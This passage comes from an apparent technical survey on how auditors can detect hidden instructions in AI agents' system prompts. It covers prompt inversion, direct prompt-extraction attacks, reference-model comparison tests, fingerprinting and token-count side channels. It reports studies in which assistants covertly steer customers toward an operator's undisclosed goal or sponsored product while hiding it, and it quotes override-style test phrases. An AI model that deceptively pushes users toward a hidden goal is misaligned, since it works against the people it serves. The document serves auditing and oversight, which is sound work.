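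Some evidence suggests that answers to ordinary tasks work too. Li and Klabjan tested output2prompt on 100 system prompts that assign the model a role. With the newer embedding model, five ordinary answers gave a higher cosine similarity than five random lines from the 64 self-descriptions, but a lower one than all 64 lines. The answers may have done better than the five lines because a full answer is usually longer than a one-line self-description. The roles were also conspicuous, so an answer would often reveal them. A concealed instruction is likely to be harder to find.

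An auditor who doesn't mind being noticed can ask for the prompt outright. Direct attacks never recovered a complete prompt in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but more recent ones work better. *Just Ask* (2026) reports obtaining system prompts from all 41 models tested and concludes that current technology cannot keep a prompt secret. Another study is titled *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). Some researchers count a text with the same meaning as a success, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does, so not every reported success is an exact copy. Direct extraction can still produce the actual wording of an instruction, which inversion seldom does for system prompts. However, the operator can recognise and block such questions, and the agent may recite something false, as Grok may have done for Tufekci. Inverting ordinary answers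 avoids the risk of being recognised and blocked, but the result still needs checking because an inverter always produces a prompt, whether or not the answers support it.

### Later methods and the access they need

The biggest improvement since 2024 came from going back to token probabilities. A model computes all of them from a much shorter list of internal values, so a fraction of the probabilities contains all the information in the rest. Nazir and colleagues calculate that for GPT-3.5, about 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities would be enough. This made it practical to record the probabilities at up to 64 successive steps instead of one. The extra steps help because some parts of a prompt only influence the answer later. In one of their examples, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt only after several tokens of the answer.

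On requests for computer code, their inverter recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for output2prompt, the previous best. On the general collection it recovered 51%. Real system prompts remained difficult. The inverter scored a BLEU of 10.8 on prompts from the GPT Store, compared with 6.3 for output2prompt on the same target model, and further training on 50 examples raised its score to 16.4. They think the training that turns a language model into an assistant also makes it less likely to reveal its system prompt. The inverter also transfers poorly between models. When trained on Llama 2 and applied to Mistral, another company's model, it had a token F1 of 37.7, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. An auditor who sees only outputs couldn't use the inverter, because it needs the model's probabilities.

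Li and Klabjan reconstruct a prompt from only five answers to it, without training a model. GPT-3.5 proposes five possible prompts based on the answers. They run each proposal, measure how many words its answer shares with the real ones, and have GPT-3.5 revise the proposal based on the differences. After five rounds, which take about 230 queries, they keep the best proposal. They report only its cosine similarity to the real prompt, 90.1, which is a weak measure of whether the wording matches. When Suhail and colleagues ran the method on 100 requests of their own, it scored 2.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording.

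The method did worst on prompts that restrict what the model may write. One system prompt told the model to act as an artist who draws any requested object in keyboard characters and never explains the drawing. All five answers were the same picture of a cat. The recovered prompt asked for a picture of a cat, which accounts for the answers but misses the original instruction. Revising it could not have helped, because it already produced the right output.

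This kind of search also depends on what a language model can detect by reading, so it can recover an instruction that shows in the text but not one that leaves only a statistical trace. In a test by Hu and colleagues, a search by GPT-5.4-mini never found a teacher's hidden love of an animal. When they repeated the test with an instruction that visibly filled the number sequences with sixes and sevens, its guesses mentioned those digits in all five runs.

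Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the target model as the decoder in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They reason that a model that can turn prompts into answers already contains much of what it needs to recover prompts from answers. They train only an encoder, which converts the answers into vectors that the target model takes as input in place of words to generate the prompt. The method requires the model's weights, but it achieves comparable results with only 20–30% of the training data.

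On 500 system prompts written by GPT-3.5, with eight answers to each, the recovered prompts had a BLEU score of 24.3, compared with 21.3 for output2prompt. GPT-4o approved 94% of them, compared with 79% for output2prompt. Only two of the 500 (0.4%) matched the original exactly. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, how well a method appears to work can depend heavily on the measure.

In the newest method, Suhail and colleagues train an inverter from scratch on text that the target model generates. They give the target a single token and let it continue for 256 tokens, then repeat this for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which produces about 38 million tokens per round. They reverse the order of the tokens in every text and train a new model on the reversed texts, so it learns to predict what came before a passage. They then train it briefly on 400 real requests paired with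 the target's answers. To recover a prompt, they feed it one answer backwards, and it writes the prompt backwards.

Suhail and colleagues report exact recovery of 65% for a small Qwen model and 17% for Llama 2, but these figures can't be shares of whole prompts. A prompt reproduced word for word scores 100 on both BLEU and token F1, so the share of perfect copies cannot exceed the average of either score. The lower average is a BLEU of 63 for Qwen and a token F1 of 12 for Llama 2, so at most 63% and 12% of the prompts could have been copied perfectly. The Qwen result is still impressive for recovery from a single answer, but the prompts were requests of 25 to 30 tokens, and none were system prompts.

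An auditor also has to identify the target model and run it without the operator's system prompt, because otherwise the hidden text would affect the training data too. But the inverter can produce several guesses from one answer. For an answer about finding out competitors' pricing strategies, one of seven guesses matched the request exactly and the other six were related questions. The auditor could then use header scores to help choose among such guesses.

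| Method | What the auditor needs | Short prompts recovered exactly | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 answers | 21% | BLEU 37 (synthetic), 6 (real) |
| Li and Klabjan | 5 answers, a model to run guesses on | Not reported | Cosine similarity only |
| Nazir and colleagues | Token probabilities over many steps | 51%, or 60% for code | BLEU 11 (real) |
| Ye and colleagues | 8 answers for system prompts, the model's weights | 10% across eight collections | BLEU 24 (synthetic) |
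| Suhail and colleagues | 1 answer, the same model without the hidden prompt | At most 63% (Qwen), 12% (Llama 2) | Not tested |

The rows come from different prompts and models, so small differences between them mean little. On Ye and colleagues' eight collections, for example, output2prompt recovered only 4% of the prompts exactly.

Even a perfect inverter can't tell apart prompts that produce the same output. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both equal 2. Similarly, an inverter can't tell whether a system prompt contains a particular instruction if the instruction's trigger is absent.

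### One concealed line among ten

Suppose an online shop gives its assistant this system prompt:

1. You are the shopping assistant of an online outdoor shop.
2. Be friendly and keep answers under 100 words.
3. Answer in the customer's language.
4. Ask about budget before you recommend anything.
5. Check that an item is in stock.
6. Give prices in pounds, including tax.
7. Explain the 30-day returns policy when asked.
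8. Do not give medical advice.
9. Send complaints to the service team.
10. When several products suit the customer, recommend the Acme one first.

The auditor cares about line 10. One inverter recovers lines 1 to 9 perfectly and misses line 10. Another recovers only lines 1 and 10. If each word counts as a token, the usual measures give:

| Recovered lines | Share of lines | Token F1 | BLEU | Reveals the preference for Acme |
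|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 92 | 84 | No |
| 1 and 10 | 20% | 45 | 8 | Yes |

The first result would be far better than anything in the literature on system prompts, but the auditor would learn nothing of interest from it. The second has a BLEU score close to what output2prompt gets on real prompts. Both score zero on exact match. GPT-4o might well rate the first recovered prompt as likely to lead to similar outputs, and the rating would be correct, because line 10 doesn't change the answer to a question about returns or the recommendation to a customer who has only one suitable tent.

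Inverters are also more likely to miss line 10 than the other lines. An inverter combines the evidence in the answers with what it learned about typical prompts. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 tells the model to favour a brand, and the answers are 20 times as probable with such a line as without it. The answers then raise the odds that the prompt contains the line from 1:999 to about 1:50, so a decoder that always writes what is most probable will leave it out. The answers would have to be about 1,000 times as probable with the line, a difference of 6.9 nats, before the decoder included it. "Be friendly" needs hardly any evidence, because so many prompts include it.

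The auditor can get that much evidence by asking suitable questions. Suppose the auditor asks for recommendations where four brands suit equally well. An assistant without line 10 would name each brand first a quarter of the time, while one with line 10 would always name Acme first. If the inverter has no information about which brand to expect, the first answer is no evidence of a preference, but each further answer that puts the same brand first multiplies the odds of a preference by four. After six answers, the odds have grown by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, which is just enough. Sixty-four self-descriptions might add no evidence, because an assistant doesn't have to choose a tent when it describes its purpose.

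The assistant won't follow a hidden instruction every time, particularly if its operator tells it to be discreet. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies customer-facing assistants with an undisclosed goal. When the instructions did not require concealment, 54.1% of replies from open models pushed the customer towards the goal. An order to keep the goal hidden reduced this to 26.2%, and a version that allowed only plain facts in a neutral tone reduced it to 21.4%. When the assistants had to write like a caring friend, 41.6% of replies still pushed the customer towards the goal. An auditor needs more answers when the operator demands more discretion, but the operator also gets less of what it wanted.

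Concealment also changes what a detector has to look for. In the same study, a detector that read only the reply had an AUC of 0.955 on covert pushes when trained on covert examples, but 0.612, not far above guessing, when trained on open ones. An inverter trained on ordinary system prompts, which rarely include orders to hide something, may have the same weakness.

In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reader can identify the covert goal in a hidden prompt from the assistant's replies. They wrote 250 prompts that give an assistant a harmless role, a covert goal and instructions to conceal it, and kept only prompts whose goal the target model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed. GPT-5.5 then read each reply without seeing the prompt and listed the instructions it inferred. A second model checked the list against the real instructions.

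In simple, single-task prompts, GPT-5.5 found 92% of the instructions. In prompts with covert goals, it found 46% of the instructions and named the covert goal in 56% of cases. The covert goals were somewhat easier to find than the other instructions, on average, probably because Gressel and colleagues kept only goals that the audited model followed. An instruction that takes effect in one conversation out of four would be harder to find from a single reply. The researchers' own tool found 84% of the covert goals, but it reads the audited model's internal activations, which an outside auditor cannot see.

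There is also no figure comparable to the 56% for innocent agents. GPT-5.5 was scored as never inventing an instruction, but the rules counted an item as invented only if nothing in the prompt or the reply supported it. A reader who sees a warm recommendation for a tent and infers a secret deal with the manufacturer could still be scored as inventing nothing. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may be too forgiving of plausible explanations.

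To judge how strongly a recovered line indicates a real instruction, the auditor needs to know how often the same method reports such a line when it isn't there. If GPT-5.5 reported a covert goal for 2% of assistants that had none, its report would favour a real goal by 28 to 1, but at 28% the ratio would fall to 2 to 1.

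## Comparing outputs with a reference

An auditor who can also question the same model without the suspected instruction can use its answers as a reference and check whether the agent's answers differ from them by more than chance would explain. The auditor needs only two batches of answers to the same questions and a *permutation test*, not a list of candidate instructions or an inverter.

Suppose the auditor asks the suspect and the reference what role religious leaders should play in a crisis, and collects four answers from each. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the vectors in this example have only one.

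1. The reference's answers score 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the suspect's score 3, 6, 7 and 8.
2. The averages are 3 and 6, so the difference is 3.
3. If the hidden prompt has no effect, the labels "reference" and "suspect" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the eight answers into two groups of four was equally likely. There are 70 ways.
4. In 8 of the 70, the averages differ by 3 or more. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the labels are arbitrary, is 8/70, or 0.11.

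Auditors usually flag a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05, so one question is not enough here. Suppose the answers to a second question receive the same eight scores. The auditor shuffles the answers to each question separately, so each group always has four answers to each question. This gives 70 × 70 = 4,900 possible divisions, of which 76 have an overall difference of 3 or more, so the p-value falls to 0.016.

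With real vectors, the auditor averages each batch and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. There are too many ways to divide the vectors into two batches to list them all, so software tries a random sample. The p-value is the share of sampled divisions in which the similarity is at or below the observed value.

### Beliefs the model must not mention

Levin and colleagues designed this version of the test to check whether someone had copied a company's system prompt. In September 2025, Kröger and Barkett used it to look for ideological steering. They collected one batch of answers under a neutral prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and another under the same prompt with a bias added. In the control pairs, both batches had the same prompt.

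In the religious experiment, the added sentence gave the model one of 20 outlooks, from Catholic to atheist, without telling it to hide this. All five questions were about religion. In the conspiracy experiment, the added text gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory, such as Pizzagate or the faked Moon landing, and typically told it to let the belief influence its answers without stating it. The five questions were about general politics, such as economic inequality and what schools should emphasise, and none mentioned a conspiracy.

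| Experiment | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
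| Real Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

The five false alarms in 196 controls come to 2.6%, which is consistent with the 5% limit that Kröger and Barkett set.

For the last row, they took the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4 and wrote a version with a conservative Christian slant. The result shows that the test can work with a prompt of realistic length. But all 37 detections concern the same heavy edit, in which they added one instruction, rewrote four others, and told Grok to weigh sources against "biblical values".

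The test detected the concealed conspiracy beliefs slightly more often than the open religious ones, possibly because most of the conspiracy prompts also told the model how to write, for example "delicately" or in "refined, subtle tones". Following such an instruction changes a model's writing whatever it believes. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed prompts that asked for the same tone without the conspiracy. Its controls were identical prompts, so the accuracies measure how well the test distinguishes a changed prompt from an unchanged one, not how well it distinguishes a biased prompt from a harmless revision.

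### A change in the wrong direction

Once the test has found a difference, an auditor will want to infer the content of the instruction from it. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this would have failed. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews under an ordinary system prompt. They then added a line, "Ignore the following: You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and collected 3,000 more. For a third batch, the line described the brightest and happiest LLM instead.

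Software scored the sentiment of each review from −1 to +1. The researchers compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two batches are at the score where the shares of reviews below it differ most. Both lines produced a statistically significant change in the distribution, with p-values around 10⁻²⁵. But the average fell in both cases, from 0.584 to 0.420 with the sad line and to 0.480 with the happy one. An auditor who inferred a gloomy instruction from the lower scores would have been wrong about the batch written with the happy line.

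The shift was too small to see in a single review, because scores within each batch varied with a standard deviation of more than 0.5, several times the change in the average. A test on thousands of answers can find a small shift that affects all of them, but it is less suited to finding a large shift that affects very few. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts in each batch, they detected a change of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time using word count alone. With 22,000 texts, they did not detect a one-point change using any of the individual features they tried. Such a test could therefore miss an instruction that takes effect in one answer out of a hundred, even if anyone who read the affected answers would notice it.

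### Identifying the model behind the agent

To obtain a reference, the auditor first has to know which model the agent runs on. Asking the agent is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists several open models whose replies identify them as ChatGPT, probably because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's outputs. *Behavioural fingerprinting* identifies a model from how it answers. LLMmap sends eight questions and uses a classifier to compare the replies with those of 42 known model versions. The classifier picks the right version more than 95% of the time.

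The questions have to work whatever the operator has put in the system prompt. If d measures how much two answers differ, a good question q makes

d(answer of model v to q, answer of model v′ to q)

large on average for different models, and makes

d(answer of v to q under prompt s, answer of v to q under prompt s′)

small for different prompts. Requests for dangerous information meet both conditions, because each model has its own way of refusing and refuses under almost any prompt. "Who created you?" also works well. For one such question, adding text that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions raised accuracy by 4%.

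When comparing outputs to find a concealed instruction, an auditor keeps the model fixed, and the best questions are those whose answers change with the prompt. LLMmap's eight questions are meant to get answers that stay the same across prompts, so they are useful for identifying which model to use as a reference but poor for the comparison itself. They are also less reliable at identifying modified models. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to identify the original model behind each of 22 suspect models, LLMmap's first prediction was correct for 5.

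Other fingerprinting tests check whether a service runs the model it advertises. A provider can save money by *quantising* the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by serving a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of answers by counting the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token or character. If both batches come from the same distribution, answers should agree as often across batches as within them. The test statistic is

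(average agreement within the first batch) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average across batches)

If all three averages are 12 positions, the result is 0. If answers agree on average at 12 positions within the first batch, 14 within the second and 10 between the two batches, the result is 6. The auditor then judges whether 6 is unusually large, for example by shuffling the labels as before.

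With 25 questions and ten answers to each, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. The test also detected fine-tuning on subjects far from its questions. After a model was trained briefly on computer code, the test detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs more than half the time.

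Gao and colleagues explain that what the auditor compares determines what the test can find. If the auditor records only whether code runs correctly, the test misses every change that leaves accuracy the same. Counting matching characters catches far more changes, including some the auditor may not care about. A hidden system prompt is one thing that can make an unchanged model look like a different one.

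### A single space

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmless system messages cause false alarms in five small open models. The reference was each model with no system message. The test then added one of three messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the models' weights never changed, any alarm was false.

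They tried three tests on text: Gao and colleagues' test, a version of LLMmap adapted to compare two batches, and the rank-based uniformity test. *DiFR* (2025) describes the last as using the reference model's probabilities to rank the suspect model's answer to each question among reference answers, typically 100 of them. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

The fourth test, the paper's own, uses only the model's choice of tool, not its text. The auditor gives the model a request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several calendar tools in random order, with different names but identical descriptions. Models habitually prefer some of these tools to others, so the test compares how often the suspect and the reference pick each one. If the reference splits its choices 60%, 30% and 10% among three tools and the suspect splits them 20%, 70% and 10%, the squared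 differences add up to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.32. The test combines these sums over 20 situations, with 50 choices in each, and shuffles the suspect and reference labels within each situation to get a p-value.

| System message added | Gao and colleagues' test | Rank test | Adapted LLMmap | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One short sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
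| Customer-service prompt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All false alarms | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

For some models, supplying a blank system prompt has a different effect from supplying none. Qwen2.5's software, for example, inserts a default system prompt if nobody supplies one, and even a blank prompt replaces that default. This makes little difference to an auditor, who cannot see whether the operator supplied a blank prompt or none at all.

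Nearly every commercial agent has a system prompt, so a text test that compares one with the bare model will usually report a difference, which is only weak evidence of a harmful instruction. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 10 of 15 harmless cases. Even if it flagged every agent with a harmful instruction, a flag would be only 1.5 times as probable with such an instruction as without one. Kröger and Barkett's accuracies do not contradict this, because their reference had the same base prompt as the suspect and lacked only the bias. An outsider who doesn't know the operator's prompt cannot construct such a reference.

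Tool choices are steadier, but they still differ enough between models for the tool-choice test to distinguish all 630 pairs among 36 models, as did Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test. In a further experiment on six models, a safety preamble never triggered the tool-choice test, but a prompt from an agent framework, which asked for one correctly formatted call from a fixed list of tools, caused false alarms in two models. Adding these 12 cases to the first 15 gives three false alarms in 27. If the test caught every instruction to favour a supplier, an alarm would be nine times as likely under such an instruction as under a harmless prompt. But Wang and colleagues did not try an instruction of that kind, so the share it would catch is unknown.

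The tool-choice test is steady partly because it reduces each answer to one of a few tool names, which an instruction that changes only the wording of a recommendation doesn't affect. Of nine third-party services, the tool-choice test accepted seven as genuine, while Gao and colleagues' test accepted one and the rank test two. Token counts suggested that five of the nine had a hidden prompt, and the tool-choice test accepted four of these five. This helps an auditor who wants to verify the model despite a hidden prompt, but not one who wants to find the prompt.

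An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that prompts about tools affect tool choices. They imagined a dishonest provider that serves GPT-5.4-mini as GPT-5.4 and prompts it to imitate the larger model. Telling the smaller model to claim the larger model's identity barely changed the test statistic, from 5.8 to 5.7 (in units of 10⁻⁵). Adding a description of which tools the larger model tends to pick raised it to 8.7, and adding examples raised it to 10.5. Repeated samples from the same model gave less than 1. The higher values show that the prompt changed the smaller model's choices, but moved them further from the larger model's. An instruction to prefer one named supplier is much simpler to follow, so I expect it to have a larger effect.

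### Would a preference for a supplier show?

Studies of advertising in chatbots have tested instructions of this kind, though not with AgentProv's method. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. In one test, the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and its instructions gently suggested favouring the sponsor. According to a summary by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

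An instruction to favour a supplier can therefore greatly change what an agent recommends. I guess that a model without the instruction would choose the more expensive flight 2% of the time. If so, that recommendation is about 41 times as likely with the instruction as without it for Grok, and 14 times as likely for Claude. Two or three such recommendations would be strong evidence that something other than the user's interest was influencing the choice.

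When one option is plainly worse, the auditor may not need a reference model, because the user's request supplies the standard. In one *AgentDecept* (2026) task, the user asks the agent to move every item rated below 4.2 from a shopping cart to a wish list, and the cart contains a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. If the umbrella is still in the cart at the end, the auditor can tell from the cart alone that the agent has not done what the user asked. But the sponsorship may come from a label in the shop's data rather than from the operator's prompt, or the agent may have made an ordinary mistake.

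An instruction such as line 10 of the outdoor shop's prompt would pass this check, because it recommends Acme only when several products suit the customer equally well. The same is true of steering that keeps to the facts. As *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out, an answer can be accurate and balanced and still direct the user towards what the company wants to sell. The auditor then has to show that the agent picks Acme more often than it otherwise would, and agents without any such instruction are far from neutral:

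- *BiasBusters* (2025) finds that models favour some tools over equivalent ones, mainly because a tool's description resembles the request more closely.
- Sellers can exploit this. *ToolTweak* (2025) raised the rate at which models selected a tool from about 20% to as much as 81% by rewriting its name and description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) also finds that providers' descriptions shift which tool a model selects.
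- Shopping agents strongly favour the first offer they receive. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study in which this made speed of response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as quality.
- Irrelevant parts of the prompt can matter too. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that giving an agent a demographic persona changed how well it carried out unrelated tasks.

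Some biases even disadvantage the sponsor. *Generative AI Advertising* describes an experiment by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents avoided products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured products that the platform endorsed. An operator that pays for placement openly may therefore benefit less than one that hides the payment.

Skewed choices are not evidence of a concealed instruction until the auditor knows how the same model chooses among the same products, with the same descriptions and in the same order. If a seller has rewritten its description to attract agents, the reference will also favor that seller's product, and the difference between suspect and reference will stay near zero. AgentProv can control these conditions because it tests a model service that accepts whatever tools the auditor sends. But a finished shopping agent comes with its operator's tools and catalogue,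 and the auditor may see neither the descriptions nor the order in which the model receives them.

Even with a perfect reference, an auditor needs many observations to detect a mild preference. Suppose the auditor tests 20 product categories and Acme sells in only one of them. In that category, the reference picks Acme 25% of the time and the suspect picks it 40% of the time. With 50 choices from each agent in that category, the auditor would probably miss the difference after correcting for testing 20 categories. For an 80% chance of finding it, they would need about 280 choices from each agent. If the instruction raised Acme's share to 75%, 50 choices from each would almost certainly be enough.

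The closest experiment to the missing test is by Wadi and Ma, who varied the party for whom a shopping agent acts. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) lists it among the existing evidence of sponsorship bias. A direct test would run the same agent with a harmless prompt, with the same prompt plus a secret preference for one supplier, and with a harmless revision of the same length, then report how often the tool-choice test flags each. The first and third conditions matter as much as the second because they show how often the test would flag honest operators.

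### What a fair comparison requires

The reference outputs must come from the same model and prompt as the deployed agent's, with only the suspected instruction removed. The agent's own earlier answers are unsuitable if the instruction has been there since launch. Answers from the bare model are also unsuitable, because it lacks the operator's routine prompt as well.

Gao and colleagues partly address uncertainty about the reference. They did not know whether an honest provider would run Llama at full or half precision, so they tested each service against both and flagged it only if it differed from both. An auditor could likewise write ten harmless prompts for a shopping assistant and flag an agent only if its outputs differ from those produced by every one of the ten. The false-positive rate stays within the limit if the honest agent behaves as it would under one of these prompts. It probably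 won't if the test compares text, because the operator's prompt will differ from all ten by more than a space. The condition is more likely to hold if the test compares tool choices.

The model must also stay fixed. Kröger and Barkett assume that it does, so any change in the answers must come from the prompt. But commercial providers update and replace models, and change how they run them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, storing the weights at 8 bits instead of full precision triggered no alarms for either of two models. At 4 bits, Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test rejected both models, and the tool-choice test rejected one. An auditor who sees only the text would struggle to tell a provider that switched to 4 bits to save money from one that inserted an instruction.

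Finally, the auditor has to correct for repeated testing, a problem that Kröger and Barkett mention but do not solve. An auditor who tests an unchanged agent every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. One who tests ten topics every week should expect about 26 false alarms a year. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/52, or slightly below 0.001. A permutation test needs many more than 1,000 shuffles to measure such a small p-value properly.

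The correction makes weak effects harder to find, but the auditor can recover some of the lost sensitivity by combining results. *Fisher's method*, which Dima and colleagues use to combine several features of a text, adds up −2 ln p over the tests and compares the sum with what chance would produce. Four weekly p-values of 0.10, each unremarkable alone, combine to give 0.018. The method assumes that the tests are independent. Reusing one batch of reference answers every week violates this assumption, because an unrepresentative batch would make the agent look different week after week. The auditor should collect fresh reference answers each time, which is possible with a second copy of the model but not when the reference is last year's outputs.

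## Token counts, timing and traffic as side channels

A smart card that encrypts messages never outputs its secret key, but the power it draws varies slightly with the numbers it is processing. Someone who measures the power closely enough can work out the key without breaking the cipher. Security researchers call this kind of leak a *side channel*, which *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes as indirect leakage through a system's behaviour, such as its timing or memory use. An AI agent's side channels include the token count of each reply, the delay before it arrives, and the size of the network packets that carry it.

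The standard attack on a smart card has three steps:

1. The attacker gets an identical card, loads it with keys of their own choosing and records its power use for each. This step is called *profiling*.
2. They measure the target card many times and average the results, because a single measurement is mostly noise.
3. They choose the key whose profile best fits the average.

An auditor who runs a copy of the agent's model under chosen prompts is also profiling, as in the estimation phase that Fairoze and colleagues describe. The auditor then collects many answers from the target and averages them to reduce noise, as with a card. If a secret shifts each measurement by d and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The shift is three times that when n = (3σ/d)². For a card with a shift of 1 unit and noise of 20, that takes 3,600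 measurements. An auditor likewise needs more than a thousand replies to detect a rise in "controversial" from 2% to 3%.

But the auditor often has no equivalent of the identical card, because they may not know the operator's routine prompt, the agent's tools or even its model. A key is also much easier to search for than a concealed instruction. The widely used cipher AES can have a key of 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. If every byte leaves its own trace, the attacker can solve the bytes separately, comparing 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸, and then check the key by decrypting a message. An instruction to recommend Acme has no fixed length and no parts that can be solved separately, and the auditor can't check a guess by decrypting a message.

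The side channels of an AI agent differ in who can observe them and in how much they reveal:

| Channel | Who can observe it | What it can reveal about hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Count of input tokens | Customers who receive the count | Its presence and length |
| Response time | Anyone who sends the agent requests | At most a rough length |
| Shared prompt cache | Other customers of the same model service | Whether a guess at the wording is right |
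| Packet sizes and timing | Anyone on the network path | The topic or type of task, but not the instruction |

### Tokens the auditor did not send

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token and report how many input tokens they counted. An auditor who knows how the model splits text into tokens can count the tokens in their own message and subtract them from the reported total. A persistent surplus suggests that the model also received text from someone else.

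Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints (individual model services) on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers. They sent each endpoint four short messages, three times each, and compared the reported token counts with their own. On realistic messages, 44% of the endpoints departed from the model's official template, the developer's standard format for conversations. That figure covers every kind of departure, including counts that were too low or changed between identical calls. Only nine endpoints reported the same number of extra tokens on every message. Five of these had one extra token, and the others had 6, 7, 12 and 25.

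The surplus of 25 tokens came from an endpoint for Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama's format, a one-character message takes 11 tokens, one for the character and ten for the markers around it. The surplus raises the count to 36. A 20-token message should take 30 tokens, and the surplus raises that to 55. Because the surplus stays the same as the message grows, it suggests a fixed piece of added text. Line 10 of the outdoor shop's prompt, which takes about 14 tokens, would fit within the 25.

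The added text may be harmless, however. Llama's official template inserts a header with the model's knowledge cutoff date and today's date. Wang and colleagues left this header out of their count because a provider may legitimately omit it. The header and its markers total 25 tokens, so a provider that followed the official template exactly would show the same surplus. Their behavioural tests also rejected this endpoint, and they attribute the rejection to the added text. If that text is only the date header, something else probably caused the rejection.

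An auditor can infer little about an added instruction's content from its length. If 1,000 candidate instructions are spread evenly over 50 lengths, an exact token count still leaves about 20, and the auditor must know the rest of the prompt to narrow the list even that far. If the rest is an unknown routine prompt of 4,000 tokens, the auditor can't infer anything about a single line from the total. A change in the total is more informative. If the count rises from 4,000 to 4,014 overnight, the prompt has probably grown by 14 tokens, although the new text could be about an ordinary topic such as returns. Replacing one line with another of the same length leaves the count unchanged.

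Many auditors won't see a token count. A customer chatting with a shop's assistant, for example, doesn't receive one because the shop pays the bill. Where a count is available, it is the provider's own figure. Anthropic's *Token counting*, a page of its developer documentation, describes its tool's count as an estimate that may include tokens the company adds automatically and doesn't bill for. A higher estimate than expected can therefore result from these tokens rather than concealed instructions, and a bill can omit text that the model received.

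*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make bills verifiable. The user signs a policy that lists, among other things, which changes an intermediary may make to a request. The parties then sign records of each call as they pass it on, and the provider must tie its charge to the exact input it accepted. With signed receipts, the system kept 94–107% of its normal throughput. The scheme could expose a gateway that inserts a sentence on the way to the model, but not an operator's concealed instruction, because the operator's own software writes the messages that the scheme protects.

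Rounding the token count doesn't hide much from an auditor who can choose the length of the message. If the Llama service rounded every count up to the next hundred, the auditor could lengthen the message one token at a time until the reported count jumped from 100 to 200. Without added text, the jump would come when the message reached 91 tokens. With 25 tokens of added text, it would come at 66. An operator can hide an edit to its prompt by padding the prompt to a constant length, and the provider can hide the prompt's length altogether by leaving added text out of the count.

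### Response times and shared caches

Response time mainly depends on how much the model writes. *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports a correlation of at least 0.987 between the number of output tokens and the generation time for models on a local machine, which means length explained at least 97% of the variation. For GPT-4o, reached over the internet, the correlation was 0.370, so length explained only 14%. An auditor can count the words in a reply, so timing is useful only for text that the operator doesn't show, such as private reasoning. An unexplained delay might mean that the model wrote more than the auditor saw, or that the server was busy.

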